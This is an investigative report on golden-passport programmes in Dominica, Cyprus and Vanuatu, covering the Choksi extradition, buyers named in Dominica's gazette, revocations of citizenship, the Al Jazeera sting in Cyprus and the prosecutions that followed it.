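India asked Dominica to hand over Choksi as an Indian citizen, arguing that he had never renounced his Indian nationality. His lawyer replied that he was no longer Indian and could not be repatriated. If Dominica had accepted India's argument, it might have been able to deport him to India as an illegal entrant, without an extradition case. His Antiguan citizenship gave him another country to return to. In July 2021 a Dominican court let him go back to Antigua for medical treatment, and Dominica dropped the illegal-entry case in May 2022.

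Later evidence supports Choksi's claim that he did not go willingly. The Antiguan police concluded soon afterwards that he had been abducted, according to The Wire. In September 2025 the Dominican government acknowledged through its lawyers that he had been "forcibly brought from Antigua to Dominica". The admission is strong evidence of force because it went against Dominica's interest in defending itself against his complaint at the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights. It does not show who ordered the abduction.

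The commission had agreed in 2023 to consider his complaints against Antigua and Dominica. A decision that a complaint is admissible only allows the case to go forward, though The Wire treats this one as showing that the two states had violated his rights. In London, Choksi is suing the Indian government and five individuals over the alleged kidnapping. In June 2025 Justice Clive Freedman rejected the claim to immunity by India and one of the other defendants.

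Whoever took him, Choksi's right to live in Antigua had not kept him safe there or stopped India from pursuing him by other means. In December 2018 Interpol issued a red notice, a request to police worldwide to locate and provisionally arrest a wanted person, and withdrew it only in 2023. By early 2021 Indian authorities had attached his assets worth 25 billion rupees (roughly US$340 million at the time).

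### Arrest and extradition proceedings in Belgium

Choksi later moved to Belgium, reportedly for medical treatment. Investigators traced him there in July 2024, according to Open Magazine's *Mehul Choksi’s Escape Nears End?*, and India sent Belgium an extradition request on 27 August. Belgium's justice ministry told Khan, for *India has moved extradition request for Mehul Choksi, confirms Belgium*, that Belgian police had arrested him on 12 April 2025. The arrest came within eight months of the request, whereas India had spent almost six years trying to get him from Antigua.

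Choksi's Antiguan passport was of little use to him in Belgium. He was not a Belgian citizen, so Belgium did not first have to revoke a right to remain. It could also extradite people to India under an early twentieth-century treaty between Britain and Belgium that India adopted in 1954. In published accounts of the Belgian rulings, the judges discuss whether the charges are crimes in Belgium, whether too much time has passed and how India would treat him. His Antiguan citizenship is not among the reasons those accounts give for keeping him in Belgium or sending him back to India.

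A Belgian court first had to decide whether the Indian arrest warrants could be enforced, and only then whether to recommend extradition. A lower court found the warrants enforceable in November 2024, except on a charge of making evidence disappear, and the Antwerp Court of Appeal agreed on 17 October 2025. The Court of Cassation, Belgium's highest court, rejected Choksi's appeal on 9 December. Rediff carried a report by the news agency Press Trust of India in which the court's spokesman said the Court of Appeal's decision therefore stood. The Court of Cassation had reviewed only whether that decision was lawful and, as Storyboard18 explained, did not judge the merits of extradition. Much of the press coverage confused the two questions, and several reports, including Free Press Journal's *Belgium's Court Of Cassation Rejects Mehul Choksi's Appeal, Upholds Extradition To India* (2025), presented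 the ruling as one for extradition.

On 3 April 2026, the Antwerp court advised the Belgian government to extradite Choksi on six of the seven counts, including criminal conspiracy, forgery and embezzlement, according to Rediff's *Belgian Court Supports Extradition of Mehul Choksi to India on Fraud Charges* (2026). The court excluded the count of tampering with evidence because that is not a crime under Belgian law. It did not decide whether he was guilty.

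The abduction matters more to this case than the citizenship does. In October 2025 the Antwerp judges found that Choksi's documents did not show he was kidnapped on India's instructions, in a passage The Wire quotes. In April they again found no direct proof of Indian involvement, but said they could not exclude a risk of torture if investigations in Antigua or Britain produced evidence linking the Indian government to the abduction. India has given assurances about his safety, prison conditions and medical care.

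The court's advice is confidential and does not bind the government, as The Wire explained before the ruling. On 4 September, Raj (2026) reported in *India renews Choksi extradition push* that Choksi was still in a Belgian jail almost seventeen months after his arrest, and that India expected to raise his case during a visit by the Belgian prime minister. The Belgian government had apparently announced no decision by early December 2026.

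The Indian proceedings have been slow as well. In July 2018 the Enforcement Directorate, India's financial-crime agency, asked a Mumbai court to declare Choksi a fugitive economic offender, which would allow the state to confiscate his property. On 17 September 2026 the court postponed its decision again to give his lawyers another chance to argue, Joshi reported in *PNB Fraud Case*. The agency's lawyer complained that Choksi's lawyers had already filed more than 100 applications. The eight-year delay has no obvious connection to his Antiguan citizenship, since any defendant with lawyers in Mumbai can file applications there. In October the agency said it would seek the same declaration against his wife, Priti, who officials believe is living in Belgium, according to Hindustan Times' *ED wants wives of Nirav Modi, Mehul Choksi to be designated as fugitive economic offenders* (2026).

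If Belgium approves Choksi's extradition, one of his lawyers, John Maes, expects the dispute to go to the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, and then to the European Court of Human Rights.

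## Dominica's published list of buyers

The public learned about Sadr and Choksi because foreign authorities pursued them. Reporters could look up thousands of less conspicuous buyers because Dominica's government had printed their names. In October 2023, OCCRP, the Government Accountability Project (an American group that supports whistleblowers) and more than a dozen media partners published an investigation based on a list of about 7,700 people who had bought citizenship of Dominica. The main article was OCCRP's *Investigation Reveals Thousands Who Bought ‘Golden Passports’ From Dominica* (2023).

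### Where the names came from

Dominica is supposed to publish the name of every new citizen in its weekly official gazette. Back issues are hard to find. In 2022 the Government Accountability Project collected dozens of them from libraries, private collections, the National Archives in Roseau and the University of the West Indies in Jamaica, according to OCCRP's *What is “Dominica: Passports of the Caribbean”?*. The issues run from 2007 to 2022, but the data for 2007 and 2008 are incomplete and no issue after March 2019 names any buyers.

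Many buyers are missing even from the gazettes for those years. OCCRP's *Implausible Budget Numbers, Undisclosed Names Raise Red Flags about Dominica’s Citizenship-By-Investment Program* compared the gazettes with the government's income from its naturalisation fee. The fee, which was US$750 until October 2017 and US$250 afterwards, raised almost US$3 million in the two fiscal years ending in 2017 and 2018. By a conservative estimate, close to 4,000 people paid it, but the gazettes for those two years named 1,664. Some of the others will have become citizens through marriage or ordinary immigration, but that can hardly explain more than 2,000 missing names in a country of about 70,000 people. Separate leaks also contained the names of more than 100 buyers who had never appeared in the gazettes.

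The European Commission put Dominica's total sales at 34,500 passports, according to VI Consortium's *EU Raises Eyebrows Over Dominica's Citizenship Sales Amid Broader Caribbean Review* (2023). If that figure is right, the reporters had the names of fewer than a quarter of the buyers.

Prime Minister Roosevelt Skerrit told parliament that Dominica had sold just under 2,000 citizenships between June 2018 and July 2019, but the gazettes named almost 4,000 new citizens between August and December 2018 alone. He may have counted each family as one sale, though the government has not said so. The number of names caused controversy in 2019 because it implied that the state should have earned far more than it reported. The gazettes stopped naming buyers that year.

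The buyers were also hard to identify. Since 2009 the gazette had given only their names, without nationalities or addresses, and clerks had often transliterated the names inconsistently from Arabic, Russian or Chinese. One Ayman became "Yman". Reporters looked for matches in leaked files and in the company registers of places such as Britain, Jordan and Hong Kong, which record an owner's nationality. About a dozen buyers confirmed their purchases when asked. Reporters could identify only a few of the hundreds of names from China and Taiwan.

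OCCRP published only names that it had verified and thought it was in the public interest to publish. This selection favours politicians, people in legal trouble and buyers who had used the passport to register a company. A careful buyer without such a trace would have been much harder to identify. The published cases show what kinds of people passed the screening but are a poor basis for estimating how many did.

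### Four buyers

OCCRP found at least 30 buyers who later faced investigation, charges or conviction, and nearly a dozen who became fugitives. It accepted that Dominica had not knowingly sold passports to criminals in these cases. Damaging information about some other buyers was public before Dominica approved them.

Asadullah Khalid, a former head of Afghanistan's intelligence agency, bought citizenship in 2017 and later became defence minister. In 2009, a Canadian diplomat had told a parliamentary commission that Khalid allegedly ran a dungeon while he was a provincial governor and was known to torture people himself. Khalid dismissed this as propaganda. Journalists and human rights groups published further allegations in the following years. OCCRP does not report that he was charged or convicted, but Dominica's rules also exclude anyone who poses a security risk to any country or has done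 something likely to bring Dominica into disrepute.

An ordinary press search in 2017 would have found these allegations. Either the vetting firm missed them or officials knew of them and approved Khalid anyway. The second explanation is plausible, because the US State Department reported in 2019, in a passage quoted by OCCRP, that Dominica did not always refuse applicants whom checks had flagged. Khalid also appears on a client list from Range Developments, a company that built a hotel with passport buyers' money. Range replied that applicants could invest only after the government had vetted them, and that other firms had handled most of the applications.

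Rakesh Wadhwa, who ran casinos in Nepal, left the country in 2010 to avoid arrest over unpaid debts to the state, according to news reports. He became a citizen of Dominica in 2016. Nepal has no criminal or civil case pending against him, but still lists him as owing the equivalent of US$6.5 million in tax. He blames his troubles on what was then a new Communist government.

Wadhwa told reporters that an American firm had vetted him. His agent, a Dubai company called Citizenship Invest, had assured him that the firm would not look at his ongoing cases. He said the firm asked him nothing beyond what was on a form and cleared him within days. Citizenship Invest did not respond to OCCRP. His account is a rare description of vetting from the buyer's side, but he could not see what the firm did, and it may have researched him without contacting him. The agent also had a commercial reason to reassure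 him.

Dominica's screening is harder to fault in the case of Mutasem Faouri and his father Fayez, who ran a Jordanian financial services firm. They bought citizenship in 2010, before any known investigation of them. Jordan's Anti-Corruption Commission first investigated them in 2011, and the authorities arrested them in 2012, according to OCCRP's *Nearly a Dozen People Bought Dominica Passports Before Going on the Run*. In May 2023 a court sentenced Mutasem to 12 years in prison and his father to 10, and the case went to appeal again.

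Mutasem avoided prison despite at least four travel bans and 17 arrest warrants. In late 2022 he registered three companies in Britain, giving his nationality as Dominican and his country of residence as the United Arab Emirates. OCCRP thinks his Dominican passport almost certainly helped him stay free, but nobody has shown that he used it to leave Jordan. A Jordanian court found that he had once bribed a police officer to warn him about arrest orders, which may have helped him more than the passport did. Neither man responded to OCCRP.

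Danhong Chen, an immigration lawyer in California, became a citizen of Dominica in October 2018. That same month, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) filed a civil complaint accusing her and her then husband of taking undisclosed commissions from immigrant investors. American prosecutors indicted them in 2019 for visa fraud, identity theft and obstruction of justice, although OCCRP's summary puts the criminal charges in the same month as her citizenship. Chen left the United States immediately after the SEC filed its complaint and was still a fugitive in 2023. She did not respond to OCCRP, and no court has tried her.

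The SEC also accused the couple of refusing to produce documents, so it must have been investigating them before it filed. Such investigations are normally confidential, so a vetting firm would have struggled to discover this one. But Chen presumably knew of it, and a question on the application form about regulators' inquiries would have forced her to disclose it or lie.

Shortly before the investigation appeared, Skerrit said that you could not blame the programme if somebody became a citizen today and got into trouble tomorrow. That is a fair defence in the Faouris' case but not in Khalid's. He also accused the government's opponents of colluding with journalists to destroy the programme.

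### Britain's visa requirement

On 19 July 2023, three months before the list came out, Britain began requiring visas from all visitors from Dominica and Vanuatu, along with Honduras, Namibia and Timor-Leste. Citizens of these countries also needed a visa to change planes at a British airport. Changes to the Immigration Rules normally wait at least 21 days, but the government feared a rush of arrivals and brought this one into force at 3 p.m. the same day. Travellers who had already booked could still arrive without a visa for four weeks.

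Suella Braverman, the home secretary, told Parliament that the way the two countries ran their schemes had shown "clear and evident abuse", including granting citizenship to "individuals known to pose a risk to the UK". The immigration-law website EIN reproduced her statement in *Statement of changes to the Immigration Rules imposes visa regime on Dominica*.

Only the replacement version of the Home Office's *Explanatory memorandum to the statement of changes in Immigration Rules* (2023) gives the same reasons. The version originally laid before Parliament said only that visas allow officials to stop high-risk people before they travel, and gave no reason specific to any of the five countries. The replacement also refers to public data on asylum claims and refusals at the border, which are relevant to the complaints about Honduras, Namibia and Timor-Leste. It gives no figures on risky buyers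 from Dominica or Vanuatu and names none of them.

Braverman did not say who had known that these people posed a risk. Dominica may have approved them despite a British warning, or only British agencies may have known, in which case Dominica's screeners could have done little. The Home Office gave OCCRP somewhat fuller reasons, citing poor due diligence, the lack of a residence requirement and new citizens' ability to change their names on Dominican documents. Charley Williams, Britain's acting high commissioner, described the concerns as "long-standing" in an announcement that SKNIS carried.

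Vanuatu's foreign minister, Jotham Napat, complained that Britain had given his government no chance to negotiate, according to the Vanuatu Department of Immigration and Passport Services' *Vanuatu unhappy with UK termination*. Skerrit was more conciliatory. Caribbean Today's *PM Skerrit Says UK’s Decision to Impose Visa Restrictions on Dominican Nationals 'Unfortunate'* reported that in a broadcast on 20 July he called the decision "unfortunate and hurtful" but acknowledged that every country may review its immigration policy. He said leading British and American firms vetted Dominica's applicants, and that the country had adopted six principles proposed by the United States, including interviews for everyone aged 16 or over. He also promised a review by a European firm.

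The interviews had become compulsory only that month, so they could not have caught any of the buyers Britain complained about. In December 2023 Dominica addressed another of the Home Office's concerns by forbidding new citizens to change their names within five years of approval. Skerrit still hoped in 2024 that Britain would reverse its decision, according to Caribbean Today's *Dominica Hopeful of Regaining Visa Free Status to the United Kingdom*.

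### The revocations

On 6 June 2024 Dominica's gazette published an order cancelling the citizenship of 68 people. Just over half were originally from Iraq and about a fifth from Pakistan, according to IMI Daily's *Dominica Revokes 68 CBI Passports*. The order said they had obtained citizenship by fraud, false representation or concealing a material fact, and that it was "not conducive" for them to remain citizens. These are the two grounds for deprivation in Dominica's Citizenship Act, according to Caribbean Broadcasting Corporation's *Dominica revokes citizenship of 68 people* (2024).

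The order did not say what each person had lied about. A few months earlier, Skerrit had warned that Dominica would revoke the citizenship of anyone who had paid less than the official minimum. Some agents offered illegal discounts, so some of the 68 may have lost their citizenship for paying too little. Others may have concealed a visa refusal or a criminal record. The number of revocations alone is weak evidence that Dominica was removing dangerous people.

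The order also did not cover the buyers OCCRP had found in the gazettes, because the 68 people it covered had all become citizens between November 2019 and May 2022, after the gazettes stopped naming buyers. Dominica's officials did not answer when OCCRP asked whether they had revoked the citizenship of any of the people it had flagged.

Two later revocations are better documented. Hossein and Abolfazl Shamkhani are sons of Ali Shamkhani, a senior adviser to Iran's late supreme leader. They held Dominican passports under the names "Hugo Hayek" and "Sami Hayek". The United States and the European Union sanctioned Hossein in July 2025, accusing him of running an oil-smuggling network, and Dominica revoked his citizenship in August. Hossein has denied owning oil companies. According to IMI Daily's *Dominica Strips Second Shamkhani Brother of CBI Citizenship Over Concealed Iranian Ties*, Dominica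 revoked Abolfazl's citizenship on 27 March 2026, saying he had concealed his father's position when he became a citizen in 2020. When that article appeared, no government had sanctioned or charged Abolfazl personally.

The brothers used the aliases to hold property in Dubai. Records there show that they bought two villas under their Iranian names in 2019 and later transferred them to the Hayek names. They bought more property as the Hayeks in 2022. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the brothers applied to Dominica under their original names or were already presenting themselves as the Hayeks, and what screeners could have discovered about their father depends on this. If officials had seen the name Shamkhani, they could easily have found out his position.

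Dominica suspended most Iranian applications on 24 March 2026, three days before the date of Abolfazl's letter. By then the United States had restricted entry for Dominicans, citing the programme. Iranians can still apply if they have not lived in Iran in the past ten years, have no assets there and have done no business with the country. Dominica had applied the same conditions before May 2022, then eased them for a time.

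In July 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned Hossein Ghorbani Zahed and Mohammad Reza Rahbar Madani as financiers of the Shamkhani network, and noted in *Treasury Intensifies Pressure on Shamkhani’s Expansive Illicit Shipping Empire* that both held passports from Dominica. Ghorbani Zahed told Dowsett and Bloss, for *Sanctioned Alleged Iranian Oil Network “Financier” Behind £25M in Luxury London Real Estate* (2026), that he had once been friendly with Hossein Shamkhani but had no business ties with him. He had his passport by July 2022, four years before the sanctions.

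The 68 people and the two brothers bring the number of known revocations to 70, or about one for every 500 passports that the European Commission believes Dominica had sold by 2023.

### Diplomatic passports and Ali Reza Monfared

Dominica has also sold diplomatic passports, according to OCCRP. A government issues these to people it describes as its representatives, who need not be citizens. Diezani Alison-Madueke, a former Nigerian oil minister, held one, but Dominica's UN representative at the time said Alison-Madueke had never received citizenship.

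The Iranian businessman Ali Reza Monfared had both. He and his family became citizens through the investment programme in 2009. After the United Nations imposed sanctions on Iran in June 2010, he sold oil for the Iranian government, and an Iranian court later convicted him of helping to embezzle some of the proceeds. In 2014 he set up a company in Malaysia to market Dominican citizenship. The company promised on its website that "no information" would go to an applicant's home country. He entertained senior Dominican officials at his house in Malaysia, and a former housekeeper told OCCRP that Skerrit was among them.

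Dominica gave Monfared a diplomatic passport in March 2015 and revoked it in 2016. Monfared's son Mehdi says his father resigned from his diplomatic role when he learned that Iran might open a case against him. In 2017, according to Mehdi, Iranian agents took his father back to Iran from the Dominican Republic, where he was seeking medical treatment. An Iranian court gave him a long prison sentence the next year. Mehdi denies that his father sold sanctioned oil directly or used his position to hide from the authorities.

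The diplomatic passport would not by itself have given Monfared immunity when he travelled with it, though OCCRP wrote that in theory it would. Under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961, immunity comes from a diplomat's post in a particular country. A state must obtain the host's agreement before it sends an ambassador, and must notify the host of the other diplomats on its staff. The host's police may not arrest an accredited diplomat, and its courts may not try him for a crime. He is also immune from most civil claims, though not from those over private business he conducts there. The host can end the arrangement by declaring him unwelcome, and his own government can waive his immunity.

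Other countries must protect a diplomat only while he is travelling to or from his post or returning home. On a business trip or a holiday elsewhere, a diplomatic passport may get him through the airport faster or let him enter without a visa, but it does not prevent his arrest. Ng Lap Seng, a Chinese billionaire, obtained a Dominican diplomatic passport before an American court convicted him of bribery.

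Monfared would have had immunity in Malaysia only if Malaysia had accepted him as a diplomat, and OCCRP does not report that it did. Dominica had cancelled his passport by the time he was in the Dominican Republic, and even a valid one would not normally have protected a man who had gone there for medical treatment.

Cancelling the diplomatic passport did not affect the family's purchased citizenship. In June 2022 Mehdi Monfared used his own Dominican citizenship to found a company in Turkey that sells Caribbean passports, including Dominica's.

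## An undercover test and a public inquiry in Cyprus

The Qatari broadcaster Al Jazeera tested Cyprus's programme by inventing an applicant who should have been rejected and filming the people who offered to help him. It broadcast the footage on 12 October 2020, and the Cypriot government scrapped the programme the next day.

Cyprus belongs to the European Union, so its citizens can live and work in every member state. Buyers of Cypriot citizenship had to invest at least €2 million, often in property, and have a clean criminal record. *#CyprusPapers, if the EU passport is for sale* (Martino, 2020) put the programme's income since 2013 at more than €7 billion.

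In August 2020 Al Jazeera published 1,400 leaked documents that, by its account, showed that convicted criminals and fugitives had become Cypriot citizens. The government answered that it had since tightened the law and its background checks. In February 2019, for example, it had barred people facing criminal investigation or prosecution, according to Global Anticorruption Blog's *The Cyprus Papers* (2020). Al Jazeera began the undercover investigation about 18 months before the broadcast, so the meetings took place after the February 2019 change.

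### An applicant with a prison sentence

Two reporters calling themselves Billy and Angie said they represented "Mister X", a rich Chinese man who had escaped to Hong Kong after receiving a seven-year prison sentence. Al Jazeera gave his crime as money laundering in one account and as bribery and corruption in another. The prison sentence should have disqualified the applicant, and Billy disclosed it from the start, according to Al Jazeera's *Cyprus officials implicated in plan to sell passport to criminals* (2020).

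A former British policeman turned fixer sent the reporters to Cyprus. There they met Tony Kay of the property agency Sold on Cyprus, who said he would find out "who has to be spoken to and who has to be paid". Antonis Antoniou, executive director of the property developer Giovani Group, suggested investing up to €20 million and said bigger investors could skip the waiting list. He referred them to Andreas Pittadjis, a lawyer licensed to file applications.

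Pittadjis offered the most specific help. He said Mister X could change his name on the new passport, put his money in his wife's name or use shell companies. A relative could also apply first, and Mister X could join later as a family member. Pittadjis said he had already won approval for a client who had spent two years in custody for corruption and money laundering. He also described an unofficial fast route in which applicants with difficult cases paid more, according to Al Jazeera's press release for *The Cyprus Papers Undercover* (2020).

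Finally, the reporters met two politicians. Christakis Giovani, a member of parliament and founder of the Giovani Group, promised to do his best. Demetris Syllouris, the speaker of parliament and holder of the second-highest office in the state, offered "full support", put the chance of success at 99 per cent and asked them not to mention his name.

One real case partly matches what Pittadjis advised. A Chinese man became a Cypriot citizen in 2015 because his wife was an investor, and he later changed his name, according to *Την αφαίρεσαν και την έστειλαν σε άλλο πάροχο* (Σιζοπούλου, 2026), an article in the Cypriot newspaper Philenews. In May 2020 Interpol's Beijing office told Cyprus about a red notice against him over alleged bribery. There is no public evidence that China already wanted him in 2015, or that the couple used her application to shield him.

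### Where the test stopped

The reporters never gave Pittadjis a copy of Mister X's passport, and no published account mentions an application. The interior and finance ministries therefore had no file to check, no bank had to decide whether to accept his money, and the cabinet, which granted citizenship, never had to rule on his case. Syllouris did not sit in the cabinet, so his figure of 99 per cent was a guess.

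The footage is good evidence that a licensed agent, a developer and two politicians were willing to discuss helping a convicted man, but weaker evidence of what would have happened next. Pittadjis may have exaggerated his earlier successes to win a rich client. The fixer chose where the reporters started, and each contact led them to the next, so the people they met are not a fair sample of Cypriot agents.

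All of those filmed denied wrongdoing. Pittadjis and Kay said they had realised they were dealing with a criminal and had played along while "fishing for more details". Giovani and Antoniou said they had been gathering information for a report to the authorities and had not wanted to tip the visitors off. Syllouris said he had provided no services and pointed to Pittadjis's report to Cyprus's anti-money-laundering unit.

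Pittadjis said he had filed that report a few days after the reporters left Cyprus without supplying the passport copy. That timing supports his explanation to some extent, since the broadcast came later. But an agent who had meant to take the business might also have reported clients who refused to produce a passport, so the timing doesn't show which account is right.

Giovani resigned his seat. Syllouris suspended himself from his duties and later stepped down. The government abolished the programme, effective 1 November 2020, citing its weaknesses and abuses. This was long before the EU's highest court ruled on whether a member state could sell citizenship.

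### What the inquiry meant by "unlawful"

The attorney-general appointed a four-member inquiry under Myron Nicolatos, a former president of the Supreme Court. Ερευνητική Επιτροπή's *Προκαταρτηκά συμπεράσματα της Ενδιάμεσης Έκθεσης* reproduces its terms of reference. The inquiry was to establish whether officials had correctly applied the laws, cabinet decisions, criteria and procedures in force at the time, so it mainly checked files against those rules.

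The inquiry's interim report, delivered in April 2021, covered 2,478 grants of citizenship from 2007 to 2016 and 417 high-risk ones made by 2020, according to Stockwatch, a Cypriot financial news site. The 780-page final report followed in June. It found that 53 per cent of the 6,779 grants made between 2007 and 17 August 2020 were unlawful.

Nicolatos said the cabinet had exceeded its legal powers when it gave citizenship to investors' relatives and to company executives, which no specific law allowed. These two groups accounted for 3,609 grants, all of the 53 per cent. The attorney-general's office had warned in 2015 and 2016 that the practice might be unlawful, but the interior ministry ignored the warnings, as Cyprus Mail's *Interior ministry ignored opinion of the AG, passport inquiry head says* (2021) reported.

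Nearly all of the 3,609 were relatives. Cyprus Mail's *Interim report on passports lists litany of irregularities* (2021) puts the share of spouses at 33.9 per cent and that of adult children and other relatives at 17.9 per cent, together about 3,500 people, which leaves about 100 executives.

The inquiry also found that a third of the remaining grants failed to meet all the programme's criteria. The first and last figures in the table come from the inquiry, and the middle one is the rest of the total.

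| Who received citizenship | Grants | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Relatives of investors, and company executives | 3,609 | Unlawful, because the cabinet lacked the power to make the grant |
| Investors who missed at least one criterion | about 1,070 | Within the cabinet's power, but against the programme's rules |
| Investors who met every criterion | 2,102 | In order |

Some of these breaches concerned property and money rather than the buyers' character. Euronews (2021) reported that 8 per cent had not made the required investment and 12 per cent had no qualifying permanent residence in Cyprus.

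The 53 per cent therefore measures how many people were naturalised unlawfully, not how many were criminals. It could include an investor's wife with a spotless record because of how she became a citizen, yet exclude an investor suspected of a huge fraud, since the law let the cabinet naturalise investors. The inquiry proposed that the authorities consider revoking citizenship in 85 cases, about one for every 80 grants. That is a better guide to how many buyers worried the inquiry, but it does not count criminals either. DOM, a property website, says three of the 85 cases concerned investors who had not kept to the conditions of their naturalisation.

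The finding still matters for screening because relatives' applications are a known route to citizenship for people who would be rejected on their own. The cabinet approved thousands of these applications after its own lawyers had questioned its power to do so. The lawyers' warning was about the whole class of grants, so it does not show that ministers ignored evidence against any particular person. The published report is heavily redacted, as Oxford Human Rights Hub's *A Golden Passport to Crime and Corruption* points out, so outsiders cannot check much of the detail.

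### Jho Low's nine years as a Cypriot

Jho Low is a fugitive Malaysian financier accused of looting US$4.5 billion from 1MDB, Malaysia's sovereign wealth fund. He applied for Cypriot citizenship in spring 2015. Local intermediaries filed the application despite a warning that he was high-risk, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cabinet revokes Jho Low’s Cypriot citizenship* (2023), and in June he moved almost €6 million into an account at Bank of Cyprus. The cabinet approved the application in September, and he received his passport the same day.

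Low was under investigation but not yet officially wanted when Cyprus approved his citizenship, according to Cyprus Mail's *Jho Low’s Cypriot passport revoked* (2024). Cyprus either missed or disregarded the investigation. Interpol issued its red notice against him only after the approval, in October 2016. The approval may have complied with the rules of the time, because Cyprus did not bar people under criminal investigation until 2019.

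It is unclear who in government had heard the high-risk warning. If the intermediaries kept it to themselves, officials had failed to look for a risk that others had already found, but if ministers knew about the warning, they overruled it.

IMI Daily's *Cyprus revokes Jho Low’s citizenship* dates the cabinet's approval to 19 September, the property purchase that alarmed the bank to 23 September, and the bank's report to the anti-money-laundering unit to October. If these dates are right, ministers could not have ignored the bank's report, because it had not yet been written, and the article is wrong to present the approval as having gone ahead despite the bank's suspicions. Low also gave the Archdiocese a cheque for €300,000 on the day of the approval, but that does not show that he paid for a favourable decision.

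Cyprus took much longer to revoke Low's citizenship than to grant it. In November 2019 the newspaper Politis printed his name among 26 investors and relatives due to lose their citizenship, according to OCCRP's *Cyprus Report Names Those At Risk of Stripped Citizenship* (2019). In March 2023 the government realised it still lacked the evidence to act. It asked Interpol for more information, and the cabinet decided in May to revoke his citizenship. Low appealed, which stopped the process for a year. An independent committee rejected his appeal on 17 May 2024, and the cabinet issued the final order on 5 June.

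Cyprus revoked Low's citizenship under a provision that applies within ten years of naturalisation to people wanted internationally for serious crimes, according to Cyprus Property Buyers' *Jho Low’s citizenship revoked* (2024). That period would have ended in September 2025. He remained a citizen for more than seven and a half years after the red notice. He had also bought citizenship of St Kitts and Nevis before he was charged, and that country eventually revoked it too.

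### How many have lost their citizenship

By November 2025, the government had decided to revoke the citizenship of 373 people (103 investors and 270 relatives) but had completed the process for only 116 of them. *7.329 citizenships were given through the golden passports and 373 were cancelled* (Vassiliou, 2025) reports these figures from an interior ministry letter to parliament, and they appear to be the latest published totals. The ministry was also considering action against another 26 investors. It counted 7,329 grants of citizenship, which is 550 more than the inquiry counted, probably because the ministry's total includes people naturalised after 17 August 2020.

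Press reports often count the decisions as if they were completed revocations. The headline of Cyprus Mail's *304 stripped of citizenship over golden passport abuses* (2025) does this, but the article reports that only 15 people in one group of 96 had officially lost their citizenship. Some investors had never deposited the required money. Others had said they could not travel to Cyprus to complete their papers when they were in fact under arrest abroad. One woman became a citizen in 2012 as an investor's wife, two years after divorcing him.

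Cyprus has completed revocations for about one in 63 grants, compared with roughly one in 500 known for Dominica. The higher rate does not show that Cyprus had worse buyers, because Cyprus commissioned a review of its old files. According to Politis, the Nicolatos inquiry had flagged almost all the investors who lost their citizenship as high-risk.

The Chinese husband who changed his name is challenging the revocation of his citizenship in court, partly on procedural grounds. His lawyer says the government sent its June 2023 letter to the old address of a law firm that no longer acted for him, so he never had a chance to object. The lawyer also argues that the alleged offence carries too short a sentence in China to justify revocation under Cypriot law. The case was still pending in late November 2026.

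### The prosecutions

After the film and the inquiry, prosecutors charged Syllouris, Giovani, Pittadjis and Antoniou. They later dropped all charges against Pittadjis and Antoniou, and withdrew the two broadcast-related charges against the politicians, Syllouris and Giovani. The remaining three charges concerned real applicants. According to SigmaLive's *“Golden Passports” case*, prosecutors alleged that the politicians had traded in influence over two applications, one by an investor's daughter and one by another investor, and had conspired to defraud the state over the second.

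On 17 February 2026 a court in Nicosia acquitted both men of all charges. The judges did not consider the footage because prosecutors did not submit it. One of the undercover journalists had left Al Jazeera and told investigators in June 2024 that she would not testify, even by video link, according to Cyprus Mail's *Legal service to appeal Syllouris Giovanis acquittal* (2026).

The majority held that phone calls asking about an application's progress did not amount to corruption, and that nobody had proved an improper payment or pressure on a civil servant. It criticised prosecutors for calling no witnesses from the finance ministry, which had assessed whether investors met the financial criteria, according to Cyprus Mail's *Syllouris and Giovanis acquitted in golden passports case* (2026). One of the three judges, Maria Loizou, would have convicted on one count of trading in influence.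 Politis' *‘Golden Passports’ Case Collapses* reports that she did not regard requests to reconsider a rejected application as innocent.

Syllouris said afterwards that the video had been edited for political purposes. The acquittal does not settle whether this is true, because the court decided a different question on different evidence. The state's lawyers announced an appeal, but there appears to have been no ruling on it by early December.

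Three other cases remain open or were open when last reported:

- In Larnaca, a court is retrying a case about three Iranians who allegedly obtained citizenship by deception. The first trial ended in acquittals in 2022, which an appeal court quashed in 2025. On 23 November 2026 the judges found that a lawyer, three of his office's employees and four companies had a case to answer, as Βάσου (2026), in *«Χρυσά διαβατήρια»*, reported. That is not a finding of guilt.
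- A case about the naturalisation of members of one family also ended in acquittals. An appeal was pending in February 2026.
- In Nicosia, the former transport minister Marios Demetriades and nine others are on trial over the allegedly irregular naturalisation of Asian investors. All the defendants have pleaded not guilty.

The Demetriades trial was due to begin on 14 September 2026, but the court postponed it after prosecutors added 25 charges, according to Cyprus Mail's *Golden passports trial postponed after 25 new charges added* (2026). The defendants then argued that police had obtained much of the evidence irregularly, and asked for a separate hearing on this. The court planned to rule on that request on 9 December, Cyprus Mail's *Golden passports trial* (2026) reported.

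None of the four cases had produced a conviction by early December 2026, more than six years after the broadcast. However, the police told parliament in November that they had frozen assets worth over €51.5 million since 2023, about half of that sum in investigations connected with the passport programme, according to Cyprus Mail's *Over €51.5m in assets frozen since 2023* (2026).

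## Vanuatu's fast approvals and its loss of visa-free travel to Europe

Cyprus closed its programme the day after Al Jazeera's broadcast. Vanuatu, a Pacific island state, still sells citizenship, although the European Union ended visa-free travel for all Vanuatu citizens because of the sales. The EU objected that Vanuatu approved almost every applicant, within weeks and without meeting them.

Vanuatu has sold citizenship on a large scale since May 2015. A single buyer pays US$130,000 and a couple with two children pays US$180,000. The European Commission's *On the suspension of the visa exemption for nationals of Vanuatu* (2024) ranks these prices among the lowest in the world. By 2024 buyers could choose between four schemes, the best known being the Development Support Program. Uglobal, a trade site, describes the citizenship sold as honorary. Its holders cannot vote or hold public office,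 but they carry the same passport as people born in Vanuatu.

### How an application moves

The buyer deals only with an agent. Vanuatu's authorised agents, called "designated agents", must be citizens who did not buy their citizenship, and must have their main registered office in the capital, Port Vila. An agent can register there and work elsewhere, and the European Commission found that agencies in places such as Dubai, Thailand and Malaysia managed the applications. The Vanuatu Citizenship Office's official list, *Designated Agents*, gives addresses in both Port Vila and Dubai for one firm.

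Agents find the buyers, collect their papers and make the first checks on them. In 2020 each agent for the Development Support Program had to bring in at least 12 applications a year, according to Best Citizenships' *Important changes to Vanuatu citizenship program* (2020), a page for prospective buyers. Vanuatu's Citizenship Office compares the papers with a checklist and sends them on for screening. It has no contact with the applicant or the applicant's home country.

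Vanuatu's financial intelligence unit does much of the screening. In 2020, the government lengthened the unit's check from 48 hours to at least 96 and raised the fee from US$2,000 to US$5,000.

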